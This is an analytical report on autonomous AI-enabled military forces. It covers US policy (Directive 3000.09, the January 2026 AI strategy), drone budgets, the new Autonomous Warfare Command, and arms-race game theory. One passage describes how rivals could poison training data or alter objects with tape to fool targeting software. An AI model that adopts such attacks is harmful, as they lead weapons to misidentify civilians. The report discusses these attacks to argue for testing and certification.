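# Autonomous AI-enabled military forces and how analysts judge the risk that rivals gain an edge

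## What an autonomous AI-enabled force is and what analysts dispute

An AI-enabled force is a military force that relies on artificial intelligence (AI) for sensing, planning, command or weapons, whether or not people still approve each attack. The United States, Ukraine and Russia all have one by this definition. There is no known example of a fully autonomous force, whose machines would plan and fight without human decisions during battle.

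American defence leaders say the country must field AI-enabled and autonomous forces quickly because China and Russia may do so first. President Donald Trump made a version of this argument in a June 2026 order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He wrote that earlier administrations had slowed the adoption of AI with bureaucracy while competitors kept deploying autonomous technology, and that his own would secure a "decisive and enduring AI advantage". The order gives no details of what those competitors have fielded, so the claim about them needs other evidence. Much of the dispute is about whether such forces could fight faster than people can think, and whether a rival's large stock of civilian data would help it build them.

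### Weapons, software and forces

An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. Such weapons are decades old. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun on American warships, can fire at incoming missiles without a sailor triggering each shot. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that wants Congress to legislate on the subject, lists the Phalanx in an April 2026 paper alongside the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems and Harpy-class loitering munitions. These munitions circle over an area until they find a target, then dive into it.

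A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or weapons to a person, who makes the decision. The best-known American example is Maven. The Pentagon (the US defence department, which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025) started it in 2017 because its analysts had more drone video than they could watch. The software marks objects of interest, and people decide what to do about them.

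Autonomy and AI are therefore different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Aegis and Patriot run on fixed if-then rules that an engineer can trace, but they can act as autonomous weapons because under some conditions nobody chooses the individual target. Maven is not a weapon, although it depends on machine learning, in which software derives its rules from examples. ARI argues that the new development is the attempt to let learned software choose targets, in cities and on the ground as well as in the fairly empty air around a ship.

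Ukraine's armed forces are a working example of an AI-enabled force. *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, puts drones' share of strike missions at roughly 80 per cent on both sides of the war with Russia. Ukraine's Delta program combines drone video, satellite pictures, acoustic sensor data and reports that civilians send to a chatbot, and software that recognises targets is in routine use. But hitting a target with one small drone still takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone to watch the sensors, an engineer to prepare the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike.

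CSIS judges that nobody has yet fielded even one drone with end-to-end autonomy, meaning a drone that can take a goal and work out the route, the target and the method of attack by itself. In the same analysis, CSIS calls Russia's V2U drone "fully autonomous", which seems to contradict that judgement unless the phrase covers only part of the mission. Even a fully autonomous drone would not amount to a fully autonomous force, which would need machines that decide where to attack, what to hold back and when to stop.

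Analysts dispute where decision support ends and an autonomous weapon begins. CSIS wants the official definition to cover the software that picks targets and assigns drones to them, as well as the drone that explodes, because the real choice may be made in the software. This argument has some merit. An officer who approves a machine's proposals with no time to check them formally makes the decision, but it would be odd to credit the officer with much of the judgement.

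### The loop and the decision cycle

Soldiers and lawyers describe the human role by its place in a "loop". With a person in the loop, someone must approve each attack. The US Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) includes some "fire and forget" missiles in this category because they steer themselves to a target that someone has already chosen. With a person on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With people out of the loop, nobody takes part in the attack once the weapon is active.

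"Loop" can also refer to the decision cycle, or OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), that a pilot or headquarters repeats throughout a fight. Sensors detect movement, people identify it and choose a response, and a unit carries it out, which changes what the sensors detect next. A side that completes the cycle sooner can act while its opponent is still interpreting the previous move.

AI mostly shortens the observing and interpreting steps, which puts pressure on the person who decides. Suppose those two steps take fifty minutes together, the decision takes five and the action takes five. Software that cuts the fifty minutes to one shortens the whole cycle from sixty minutes to eleven, and the human decision's share of it rises from a twelfth to nearly half. A commander who wants to go faster still will look at the decision next, and may move people from in the loop to on the loop. Some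 theorists expect this process to end in a "battlefield singularity", the point at which human thought can no longer keep up with the pace of combat.

### What Pentagon policy requires

The Department of Defense sets American policy on such weapons in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), first issued in 2012. Its central rule is that these weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

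A 2018 US government white paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, treats "appropriate" as a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, settings and even functions of the same weapon. The rule's requirement for human judgment means that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not that they must control it manually. A commander can provide that involvement without approving each shot.

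The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). It also does not require a person in the loop. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that this phrase appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy while the 2012 version was in force.

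The directive mainly imposes procedure. Builders must test a weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator. Three senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before troops receive it, though the deputy secretary of defence can waive these reviews for an urgent military need. A substantial change to the algorithms, the targets or the surroundings can mean that the weapon must pass both reviews again. This is awkward for software that improves through frequent retraining. Wood and Hamilton (2026) observe in *Winning by the Rules* that testing can take longer than a supplier needs to produce the next version.

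One exemption from the senior review covers weapons that defend bases, crewed ships and vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks", provided that an operator supervises them and that they target objects such as missiles, not people. The Pentagon thus already makes an exception for a narrow task in which approving each shot could take too long. ARI's proposed law would also exempt time-critical defence from its guarantee that a person has at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal attack. It is unclear how far the exception will spread from missile defence to the rest of war.

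The Pentagon did not change the directive in 2025. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service gave January 2023 as the date of the latest revision. Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, by early September, and a review every year after that. No revised text is publicly known, and on 23 September Wood and Hamilton still treated the senior review as the rule in force. Congress may yet write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a Senate committee's draft defence bill that would do so and would make the vague phrase about judgment more specific. For instance, operators would need a means to stop the weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it chose its targets.

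Outsiders can see little of how the review works. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through it. The pace of American development, which those arguing for haste consider too slow, is therefore partly secret.

### Three forecasts from 2020

The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (November 2020) sorted expert opinion about AI's effect on combat into three views: minimal, evolutionary and revolutionary. Its remark that AI had not yet entered combat "in a serious way" dates from before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The three categories are now mainly useful as a record of what people expected and why.

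Almost no experts thought AI would remain inconsequential forever. The argument that it would have minimal effect rested on several possible obstacles. Safety problems might prove insoluble, or the algorithms then in use might reach their limits within about ten years. Peacetime militaries might be too rigid to adopt what worked, and users might lose trust in the technology if products were oversold.

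Most analysts expected at least an evolutionary effect, in which AI makes existing weapons and staff work faster and more efficient but is limited to narrow tasks under human oversight. A sizeable group expected a revolution, in which machines take over the fighting and tactical planning, large numbers of cheap weapons replace a few expensive ones, and combat may speed up until machines act faster than humans can decide. Some of this group expected whichever side achieved this first to dominate. Others feared instability, because very fast weapons put the defender at a disadvantage and so encourage a first strike.

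Six years later, the minimal view has held up worst. Algorithms kept improving, and by early 2026, according to press reports that ARI cites, the US military was using Claude, a general-purpose language model, inside Maven in its war with Iran. The point about rigid institutions has held up better. CSIS describes how the US Army, Navy and Air Force are each building their own version of the network meant to connect them. However, the Pentagon is now setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

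One forecast about a revolution in warfare, that quantity would displace quality, has partly come true. By CSIS's count, Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025 and only 222 cruise and ballistic missiles. But this is evidence about low cost more than about AI, because the basic Shahed flies to coordinates its crew enters before launch.

The forecast that combat would outrun human decisions has weaker support. At a Washington hearing in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the targets (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). ARI has a similar worry about Iran, where AI-assisted targeting raised the tempo of strikes and the same operations also produced targeting errors. These critics describe people with too many targets to check,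 which is a serious problem, but one a commander could in principle relieve by striking fewer targets. The revolutionary forecast depends on a stronger claim, that the side that pauses to check targets will lose the battle.

The crew of three to six behind each small drone fits the evolutionary view best, and so does the argument in *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026). Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan, thinks autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean but not in close ground combat, where a figure in a window could be hanging laundry or preparing to fire. He describes a 2009 firefight in which he authorised his snipers and machine-gun team to shoot after their reports and radio intercepts all supported the same conclusion. The fire struck the wrong place and wounded two Rangers. The example can also be used against his argument, since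 the judgement that failed was human and Ramos himself accepts that software able to flag contradictions might have changed the outcome. He bases his claim that AI cannot replace people in close ground combat on experience and argument, and offers no trial of a machine in such conditions.

The labels are hard to test because nobody has specified how large a change would count as revolutionary or when it would have to happen. People who expect a revolution can always say it has been delayed. It is more useful to break the argument for moving quickly into claims that evidence could count against.

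### The argument as a chain

With the unstated steps filled in, the case runs as follows:

1. A rival has the technology and the data.
2. It turns them into working forces.
3. Those forces outpace human decision.
4. The lead lasts.
5. So the United States must speed up.

Records of Chinese research and purchases help analysts judge whether a rival has the technology. Evidence about the data comes from studies of whether a model trained on civilian material still works on military scenes. Models suffer from domain shift, the loss of accuracy when conditions differ from those in training. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead pictures of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. A vast archive of city streets may therefore be less useful to a targeting program than its size suggests.

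Whether a rival has working forces is a separate question. Chinese officers' writings are evidence of what they intend, and purchases show what the Chinese military is trying to acquire. Analysts compare forces to estimate what each side has, but only war shows whether the equipment works against an enemy who jams it and shoots back.

Theory explains how faster decisions could give a force an advantage, and experiments that set machines against human pilots and planners test this under restricted conditions. Evidence from wars is needed to show whether deciding takes the most time, or whether moving, aiming and resupplying do.

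Analysts disagree most sharply about whether a lead would last. CSIS compares the country that first builds the software layer for autonomous warfare with the country that built the first nuclear weapon, which it says held the advantage "for a generation". But the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, only four years after the United States, and software may spread even faster. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2020 that a thief with the plans of a fighter aircraft needs years to find the materials and learn to manufacture it, whereas stolen code works at once. It also reported the Pentagon's fear that, without faster adoption, an American advantage would be fleeting. Combat experience is harder to steal, so if a lead lasts anywhere, it might be there. The relevant evidence comes from models of arms races and comparisons of forces.

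Official documents and budgets, such as the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy with its call for "wartime speed", show that American leaders accept the conclusion, but not that it is correct. The conclusion doesn't follow from the first four claims alone, because it also requires that haste improve matters. Haste might not help if hurried weapons fail more often or if the rival hurries too, and analysts use models of arms races to try to work out when that happens.

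If each of the first four claims had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, all four together would have a chance of about 41 per cent. That would still worry any defence ministry, and some arguments for moving quickly rely on fewer claims. For example, a rival with enormous numbers of cheap, remotely piloted drones would be dangerous even if people could keep up with the fighting. But that danger is a much stronger reason to buy drones and defences against them than to take people out of the loop.

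## Official documents and budgets on the pace of US adoption

American officials have cited rivals as a reason to build autonomous systems since at least 2014. Over the next twelve years, they considerably changed their assessments of what those rivals had and their views on how involved people should remain.

### From the Third Offset to Replicator

In November 2014, Defence Secretary Chuck Hagel launched the effort that became the Third Offset Strategy. The Pentagon uses "offset" to mean a technical advantage that makes up for an opponent's larger numbers. The first two offsets were nuclear weapons and precision-guided weapons, but by 2014 China and Russia had precision weapons too. Robert Work, the deputy secretary who led the search for a third, looked mainly to machines that would help people decide faster. In a speech in December 2015, he pointed to China's heavy investment in robotics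 and to a prediction by Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, that robotic units would soon be able to fight on their own. Work still wanted only people to decide on lethal force, except in defence against attacks at machine speed.

In July 2017 a senator told General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, that adversaries might not share American scruples about autonomous weapons. Selva replied that he would keep the existing restrictions anyway, because he did not think it "reasonable for us to put robots in charge" of whether to take a human life. He did want the military to study such weapons and find their weaknesses. Later documents often blur this distinction between studying the weapons and adopting them. A rival's new weapon is a reason to prepare for it, but a jammer or a decoy may be better preparation than a copy of the weapon.

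The National Defense Strategy of January 2018, issued under James Mattis, made long-term competition with China and Russia, rather than terrorism, the Pentagon's main concern and promised broad investment in autonomy and AI. It also argued for haste regardless of any particular Chinese or Russian programme, because much of the new technology would come from commercial firms and be available to everyone. The advantage would go to the country that put it to military use best.

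In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced that the Pentagon's Replicator programme would field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. She said it would help overcome China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and people. The 24-month deadline passed in August 2025, and press reports put deliveries by then in the hundreds.

DroneXL (2026), a trade news site, reports that Pentagon leaders moved the Replicator programme to Special Operations Command in late 2025 after it struggled to meet its targets, and that the Wall Street Journal had exposed a string of test failures that September. A new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), then took over the work. Replicator had high-level backing, a named opponent and a deadline, so a lack of urgency is a poor explanation for the shortfall. The test failures suggest that some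 of the systems weren't ready, and pointing to China's numbers could not make them ready.

### The January 2026 strategy

The Department of War (2026) issued its current AI strategy on 9 January 2026 as a six-page memorandum from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary. Hegseth told every part of the Pentagon to become "AI-first". He called military AI a race, and at one point an arms race, but did not name a rival country or describe a rival system.

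He also assumed that the United States is ahead. He wrote that the military "must build on its lead", which he dated to Trump's first term. Trump's June order instead described American delay while competitors kept deploying. Both could be true, since a lead can shrink, but neither man gave a measurement of the gap. If the country must speed up whether it is ahead or falling behind, that conclusion depends little on evidence about the rival.

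The memorandum sets up seven "pace-setting projects", several of which involve AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks of many steps by itself.

| Project | Area | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Swarm Forge | Warfighting | Elite units and technology firms find, test and scale up new ways of fighting with and against AI |
| Agent Network | Warfighting | AI agents help manage battles and support decisions, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike |
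| Ender's Foundry | Warfighting | Faster simulation keeps US forces ahead of adversaries that use AI |
| Open Arsenal | Intelligence | Technical intelligence becomes weapons "in hours not years" |
| Project Grant | Intelligence | "Dynamic pressure" replaces static postures as a means of deterrence |
| GenAI.mil | Enterprise | Three million staff get commercial AI models, at all classification levels |
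| Enterprise Agents | Enterprise | AI agents take over parts of routine administrative work |

Each project has a single leader, who reports progress every month and had six months, until 9 July, to give a first demonstration. Every service, command and agency also had 30 days to name at least three projects of its own to follow these. The Chief Digital and AI Office ranks all of them by speed and impact.

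Most of the strategy's projects are software for people to use. Only Swarm Forge clearly involves drones, and Hegseth did not say how much those drones would decide. Agent Network is the most relevant to whether combat will become too fast for human thought, because it extends to the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to hitting it. But Hegseth classed it as decision support, so in principle a person still decides. The strategy is therefore much better evidence of a push for an AI-enabled force than for a fully autonomous one.

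Hegseth also wanted the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing suppliers. The deadline depends on when American companies release models, so it would apply even if China stopped all military AI work. Thirty days may be enough for a program that drafts letters, but Directive 3000.09 can require new reviews after a substantial change to the algorithms in an autonomous weapon. Hegseth did not explain how the two rules fit together.

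A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly under the Pentagon's research chief can waive any requirement not set by statute. The memorandum's list of "blockers" to remove includes limits on data sharing, security approvals for software, hiring rules, and "test and evaluation and certification". Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not statute, so on a plain reading the board could waive the senior review of autonomous weapons. The directive itself allows only the deputy secretary to waive that review. A lawyer might argue that the directive's own procedure takes precedence, and the memorandum does not mention the directive. The Senate committee's plan to write parts of the directive into law would remove this possibility for those parts, because the board cannot waive statutory requirements.

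Companies that sell AI models usually forbid some uses. Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to use models without such restrictions on lawful military applications, and gave his acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Neither the directive nor any American statute bans autonomous weapons, so a supplier that accepts the new wording can no longer use its contract to keep its models out of them.

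In his most quoted sentence, Hegseth told the Pentagon to accept that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how closely a system's behavior matches what people intend. Hegseth did not define the word, and he may partly have meant agreement among offices, since he complained about bureaucracy in the same pages. On the usual reading, he was comparing the expected harm from defeat or heavier casualties caused by slow adoption with the expected harm from systems that misbehave, but he did not estimate the probability or severity of either.

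Whether imperfect alignment is acceptable must also depend on the project. An agent that mismanages a strike may kill the wrong people, which is far worse than the afternoon lost when an agent misfiles a travel claim. It would be quite reasonable to accept imperfect alignment in Enterprise Agents and refuse it in Agent Network, but the memorandum applies one judgement to both.

The metrics Hegseth ordered also favour speed. Staff must track how quickly the projects deploy, how long their cycles take, how much people use the tools and how the tools affect missions, but he did not ask for a count of errors. Commanders who hold exercises without meaningful use of AI face a budget review.

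### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Virginia. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Normally, services such as the Army and Navy recruit, train and buy equipment, and the combatant commands use the resulting forces in operations. Special Operations Command is the main exception, since it also buys some of its own equipment. Hegseth wants "service-like authorities" for the new command too, so that the people who fight with drones can also choose and pay for them.

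Vincent's *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) reports that the speech also introduced specialist careers in autonomous warfare in each service. A temporary team called Project Agincourt has a year to prepare the command. Owen West, who was running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior enlisted Navy SEAL, lead the team and report directly to Hegseth.

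West and Strasiser set the timetable in a 30 November memo. They wanted instructions sent to the forces by 4 December and talks with Congress about the command's powers by the end of the month. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of a four-star officer as commander by 7 January 2027. The command should be able to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

Congress has to create a new combatant command by law. Vincent reports that the memo includes a fallback if Congress does not act, in which the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has. That might produce a headquarters on time, but a weaker one, because the next secretary could take the powers back.

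The plan has support in Congress. In June, almost four months before Hegseth's speech, senators had proposed a four-star command for robotic warfare in their draft defence bill, according to Novelly (2026) in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command*. Hegseth had earlier planned a smaller "sub-unified" command, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig noted in its guide to the budget. Such a command sits beneath an existing one. Cancian (2026), in *Reshaping Defense*, a CSIS commentary on the Quantico initiatives, finds bipartisan support for some of them and opposition to others, and expects a long process for all.

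Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and AI-enabled targeting. He told the audience that the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt, and that no single type of drone would win a war. *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) likewise describes the aim as repairing a purchasing system that cannot keep up with technology. The Pentagon approved a mission to lead "in autonomous warfare", but the equipment the command is to build and sustain is described only as "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", which could include drones flown by a pilot on the ground.

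### The budget request

In April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for DAWG in the fiscal year beginning that October, up from the $225.9 million it received for the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) describes this as apparently the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

The rise is about 240-fold, but the two figures do not count the same things. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the new request brings together "all unmanned efforts", including procurement, maintenance and training. Much of that money used to be in other accounts. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) offers a fairer comparison. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in fiscal 2026 and $53.6 billion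 for "autonomy, drone platforms and contested logistics" (supplying troops under attack) in fiscal 2027. That is a fourfold increase, still very large for a single year.

The request for countering drones seems to have grown even faster, from $3.1 billion to $21 billion, but the true growth must be smaller because the later figure also covers munitions and the collaborative combat aircraft, an uncrewed jet that flies with piloted fighters.

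Nearly all of DAWG's money depends on a bill that may never pass. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that only $1 billion of the $54.6 billion is in the regular budget. The other 98 per cent is in a planned reconciliation bill, which a Senate majority can pass without the 60 votes that most bills need to overcome opposition. In April, Breaking Defense already thought the bill's prospects were dim, with midterm elections coming. Myers's *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (2026) reports that in October the Autonomous Warfare Command's start-up money still depended on a reconciliation bill whose passage was in doubt.

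If the bill fails, DAWG would be left with the $1 billion in the regular budget, a little over four times its previous budget. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, gave practical reasons for taking this risk. He said reconciliation money stays available longer and suits one-time increases and technology that changes quickly. These are sensible arguments for flexibility, but a government that thought it would lose a war without this money might have put more than a fiftieth of it in the regular budget.

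The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* begins with foreign threats, naming China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as rivals. The committee recommended about $92 billion more than the administration's discretionary request, for munitions, shipbuilding, drones and several other areas, but warned that "one-time infusions of cash alone" would not bring progress. It attributed delays mostly to domestic weaknesses that the year's military operations had exposed: shallow stocks of munitions, limited factory capacity, slow purchasing of new technology and slow learning from other countries' wars.

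None of these totals shows how much the Pentagon would spend on weapons that choose their own targets. The $53.6 billion covers remotely piloted drones, supply vehicles and software. When Hurst presented the request, he called "manned-unmanned teaming" the future of combat, which implies that people will still be fighting alongside the machines.

### How much of the pace rivals explain

Rivalry with China and Russia is a good explanation for why the United States wants autonomous forces, but a weaker one for the pace of adoption in 2026. The two countries were already the Pentagon's main concern in 2018, yet the request for autonomous systems quadrupled only now, so rivalry alone cannot explain the increase. China's display of new uncrewed weapons at a parade in Beijing in September 2025 fits the timing, but so do several other causes.

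Officials cite Ukraine most directly. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who presented the budget with Hurst, said that drones now change "in a timeframe of weeks", while American defence production takes years. He told DefenseScoop that the US military needed to learn from Ukraine's ability to fight drones with drones, cheaply and in large numbers. The lesson is partly about a rival, since Ukraine is fighting Russia. But it would be useful to the Pentagon against other opponents too, because almost any of them could obtain cheap drones.

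West and Strasiser included "winning the cost exchange" in the new command's mission. Suppose an attacker's drone costs $50,000 and the defender stops it with a $1 million missile. The defender spends twenty times as much as the attacker and may run out of missiles even if every one hits. This is a strong argument for cheap interceptors and drones, whether or not the attacker uses AI.

Commercial progress explains much of the January strategy. Hegseth wrote that the race was "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in the American private sector. A military that sees civilians using far better tools than its own staff has a reason to hurry, whatever its rivals are doing. This cause overlaps with rivalry, since the 2018 strategy had warned that everyone could buy commercial technology. But it fits the timing of the 30-day rule better than any known Chinese programme does.

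Recruitment problems probably explain little of the pace of US adoption. The Army missed its 2022 recruiting goal by about 15,000 people, which gave planners a motive to replace soldiers with machines. But it met its goals in 2024 and 2025, just before the largest budget request for autonomy. Hegseth did ask for faster hiring of technical specialists and expected a faster Pentagon to attract them, but he offered no evidence that it would.

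Companies stand to gain from haste, whatever its cause. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of the weapons maker Anduril, was a special guest at the Quantico speech, where Hegseth also announced Project Meridian, which will identify the technologies the military must master. Luckey will direct the project with Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House. At least two of the three thus have a commercial interest in which technologies it selects. ARI says that once a programme is under way, it also acquires supporters who make it hard to change. The directors' commercial interests are good evidence of a conflict of interest, but they do not show that lobbying produced the $54.6 billion.

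Rivals seem to set the general direction of US adoption, while the war in Ukraine and the commercial AI industry seem to account for at least as much of the recent acceleration as rivals do. The public documents are not enough to separate these influences more exactly, because officials cite the reasons most likely to persuade Congress and voters.

### Public support when rivals have the weapons

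Survey experiments suggest that rivals are a persuasive reason to adopt autonomous weapons. Researchers give randomly chosen groups different information and then ask everyone the same question, so any difference in the answers beyond chance must come from the information. Michael Horowitz, who later oversaw the 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09, ran two such experiments on Americans for *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had found wide opposition to autonomous weapons but had asked about them without any context.

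Horowitz found that public opposition to autonomous weapons depended on the situation. People were significantly more likely to support developing the weapons when they had reason to fear that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more likely to support using them to protect American troops. He concluded that nobody should make confident claims about what the public thinks of a technology it barely knows.

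In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka tested three worries about autonomous weapons on a large American sample: that the weapons make mistakes, that nobody would be responsible for the results, and that death by machine is undignified. Attitudes depended strongly on whether people believed the weapons made more errors than systems under human control. Concern about dignity had limited effects, and concern about responsibility had no significant effect. The experiment did not test the effect of rivals, so it does not show whether news of a Chinese weapon would affect attitudes more than news of an American malfunction.

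The 2016 result is also ten years old, and Americans have since seen years of drone footage from Ukraine. Respondents could express support without paying for anything or sending anyone to fight. If the effect persists, though, it makes official documents harder to interpret. A politician who wants a larger drone budget for any reason benefits from mentioning China, so the mention is weak evidence that China was the reason.

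### Binding limits and the Pentagon's answer

ARI argues that capable rivals are a reason for caution. Such an enemy will study how an autonomous weapon behaves and exploit the patterns it finds. It might corrupt the training data so that the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones. It might also alter objects the weapon has to recognize. Researchers have used a few pieces of tape to make image-recognition software classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A weapon therefore needs more testing before it is used against a rival with a better intelligence service.

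ARI therefore wants Congress to write its five-second minimum into law, though a commander could waive it when the mission required and notify Congress. It also wants the law to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. The supplier would have to document the training data and its gaps, the known ways the system fails, and the settings where it should not be used.

ARI bases its five-second figure partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. People given less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of a situation, and their understanding kept improving up to about seven seconds. The figure is a rough guide at best, because judging a target is a different task from judging a road, and ARI itself calls five seconds a bare minimum.

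The combat cases that ARI relies on support certification and better training much more than they support its five-second rule. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot air-defence crew had less than ten seconds before it shot down a British Tornado jet. The Army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Some days later an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" as a precaution, without realising that the system would then fire automatically, and it hit another friendly aircraft. More time would not have helped someone who misunderstood the control. ARI also argues that the difference between manual and automatic operation loses its meaning at ten seconds or less, yet its own minimum is five. Its proposed law would exempt time-critical air defence.

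Jamming is the hardest case for ARI, which concedes that autonomy is most useful when an enemy has cut the link between weapon and operator. If a weapon has to wait for an operator it can't reach, it is useless. China and Russia would both try to jam American forces, so commanders in a war with either might use the waiver routinely.

The Pentagon's answer to such proposals is in the January memorandum, where Hegseth listed testing and certification among the blockers and judged slowness the greater risk. The 30-day rule would also make ARI's second proposal harder to apply. A certificate issued before the contract covers one version of a model, and the Pentagon might be using the next version a month after that version's release. To mean much, certification would have to cover updates too, which would require either very quick tests or dropping the 30-day rule.

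Both sides also cited rival powers in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, over the company's limits on military use. In a February 2026 statement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted much of the Pentagon's premise, writing that democracies needed AI to defeat autocratic adversaries and that even fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence. But he thought current models were too unreliable for such weapons and refused to supply them for that purpose. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told CBS News that the military had to prepare for what China was doing and would not promise a company in writing to limit its own defence. His reply addresses who should decide, but not Amodei's claim about reliability, since China's progress does not make the weapons more reliable.

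## Models of an arms race and when speed makes a state safer

The argument for moving quickly assumes that a state becomes safer by arming faster. The security dilemma, which John Herz named in 1950 and Robert Jervis analysed in 1978, gives a reason to doubt this. A state builds up its forces to defend itself. Its rival cannot be sure that the new forces are defensive, so it builds up too, and both end up less secure. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on failures of coordination, describes the harshest form of the dilemma, in which each state gains by arming whatever the other does, both would be better off if both showed restraint, and nobody can enforce a bargain between them.

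If the United States bought thousands of attack drones to stop a Chinese landing on Taiwan, Chinese planners would have to consider that the same drones could attack ports on the mainland. AI makes such judgements harder because much of it can't be seen from outside. A satellite can photograph a new destroyer, but not a software update that lets existing drones choose their own targets. The Congressional Research Service pointed out in 2020 that buying AI will mostly not produce "countable objects", since the algorithm becomes part of a larger system.

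### Two small games

Game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose, helps analysts work out when a state benefits from racing. Suppose two states each decide whether to race to build AI-enabled forces or hold back. The table gives one state's score for each outcome in two versions of the game.

| Outcome for one state | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
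| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, racing is always the better choice. It scores 4 instead of 3 against a rival that holds back, and 2 instead of 1 against a rival that races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, presents a negotiation over autonomous weapons as a prisoner's dilemma. A defence minister can either sign a verifiable limit, which keeps rough military parity and makes accidental escalation less likely, or accelerate. The scenario was written as a prisoner's dilemma, so it is no evidence that real ministers face the same payoffs.

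In the second game, the best choice depends on what the rival does. If the rival holds back, holding back scores 4 and racing scores 3. If the rival races, racing is still better, with a score of 2 compared with 1 for holding back. Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. If the scores measure real amounts and not just an order of preference, holding back is worth 4p + (1 − p) on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better when p is above one half.

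In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) would be this second kind of game, a "trust dilemma". Their payoffs, which are illustrative and not measured, give each side 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

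The two games in the table differ only in whether a lone racer does better than it would under mutual restraint. That depends on how long its lead lasts and how much harm its accidents do. For example, mutual restraint might be worth 3 points and each year of a lead another half point. If the lead lasts four years and accidents subtract 1 point, the lone racer gets 3 + 2 − 1 = 4, as in the first game. If the rival catches up after one year, the lone racer gets only 2.5 and would have done better to hold back. The result is the same if the lead lasts four years but accidents subtract 2.5 points. A shorter lead also does less harm to the state that waited. In these terms, Hegseth's judgement that moving too slowly is the greater risk is a claim that leads last or that accidents do little harm.

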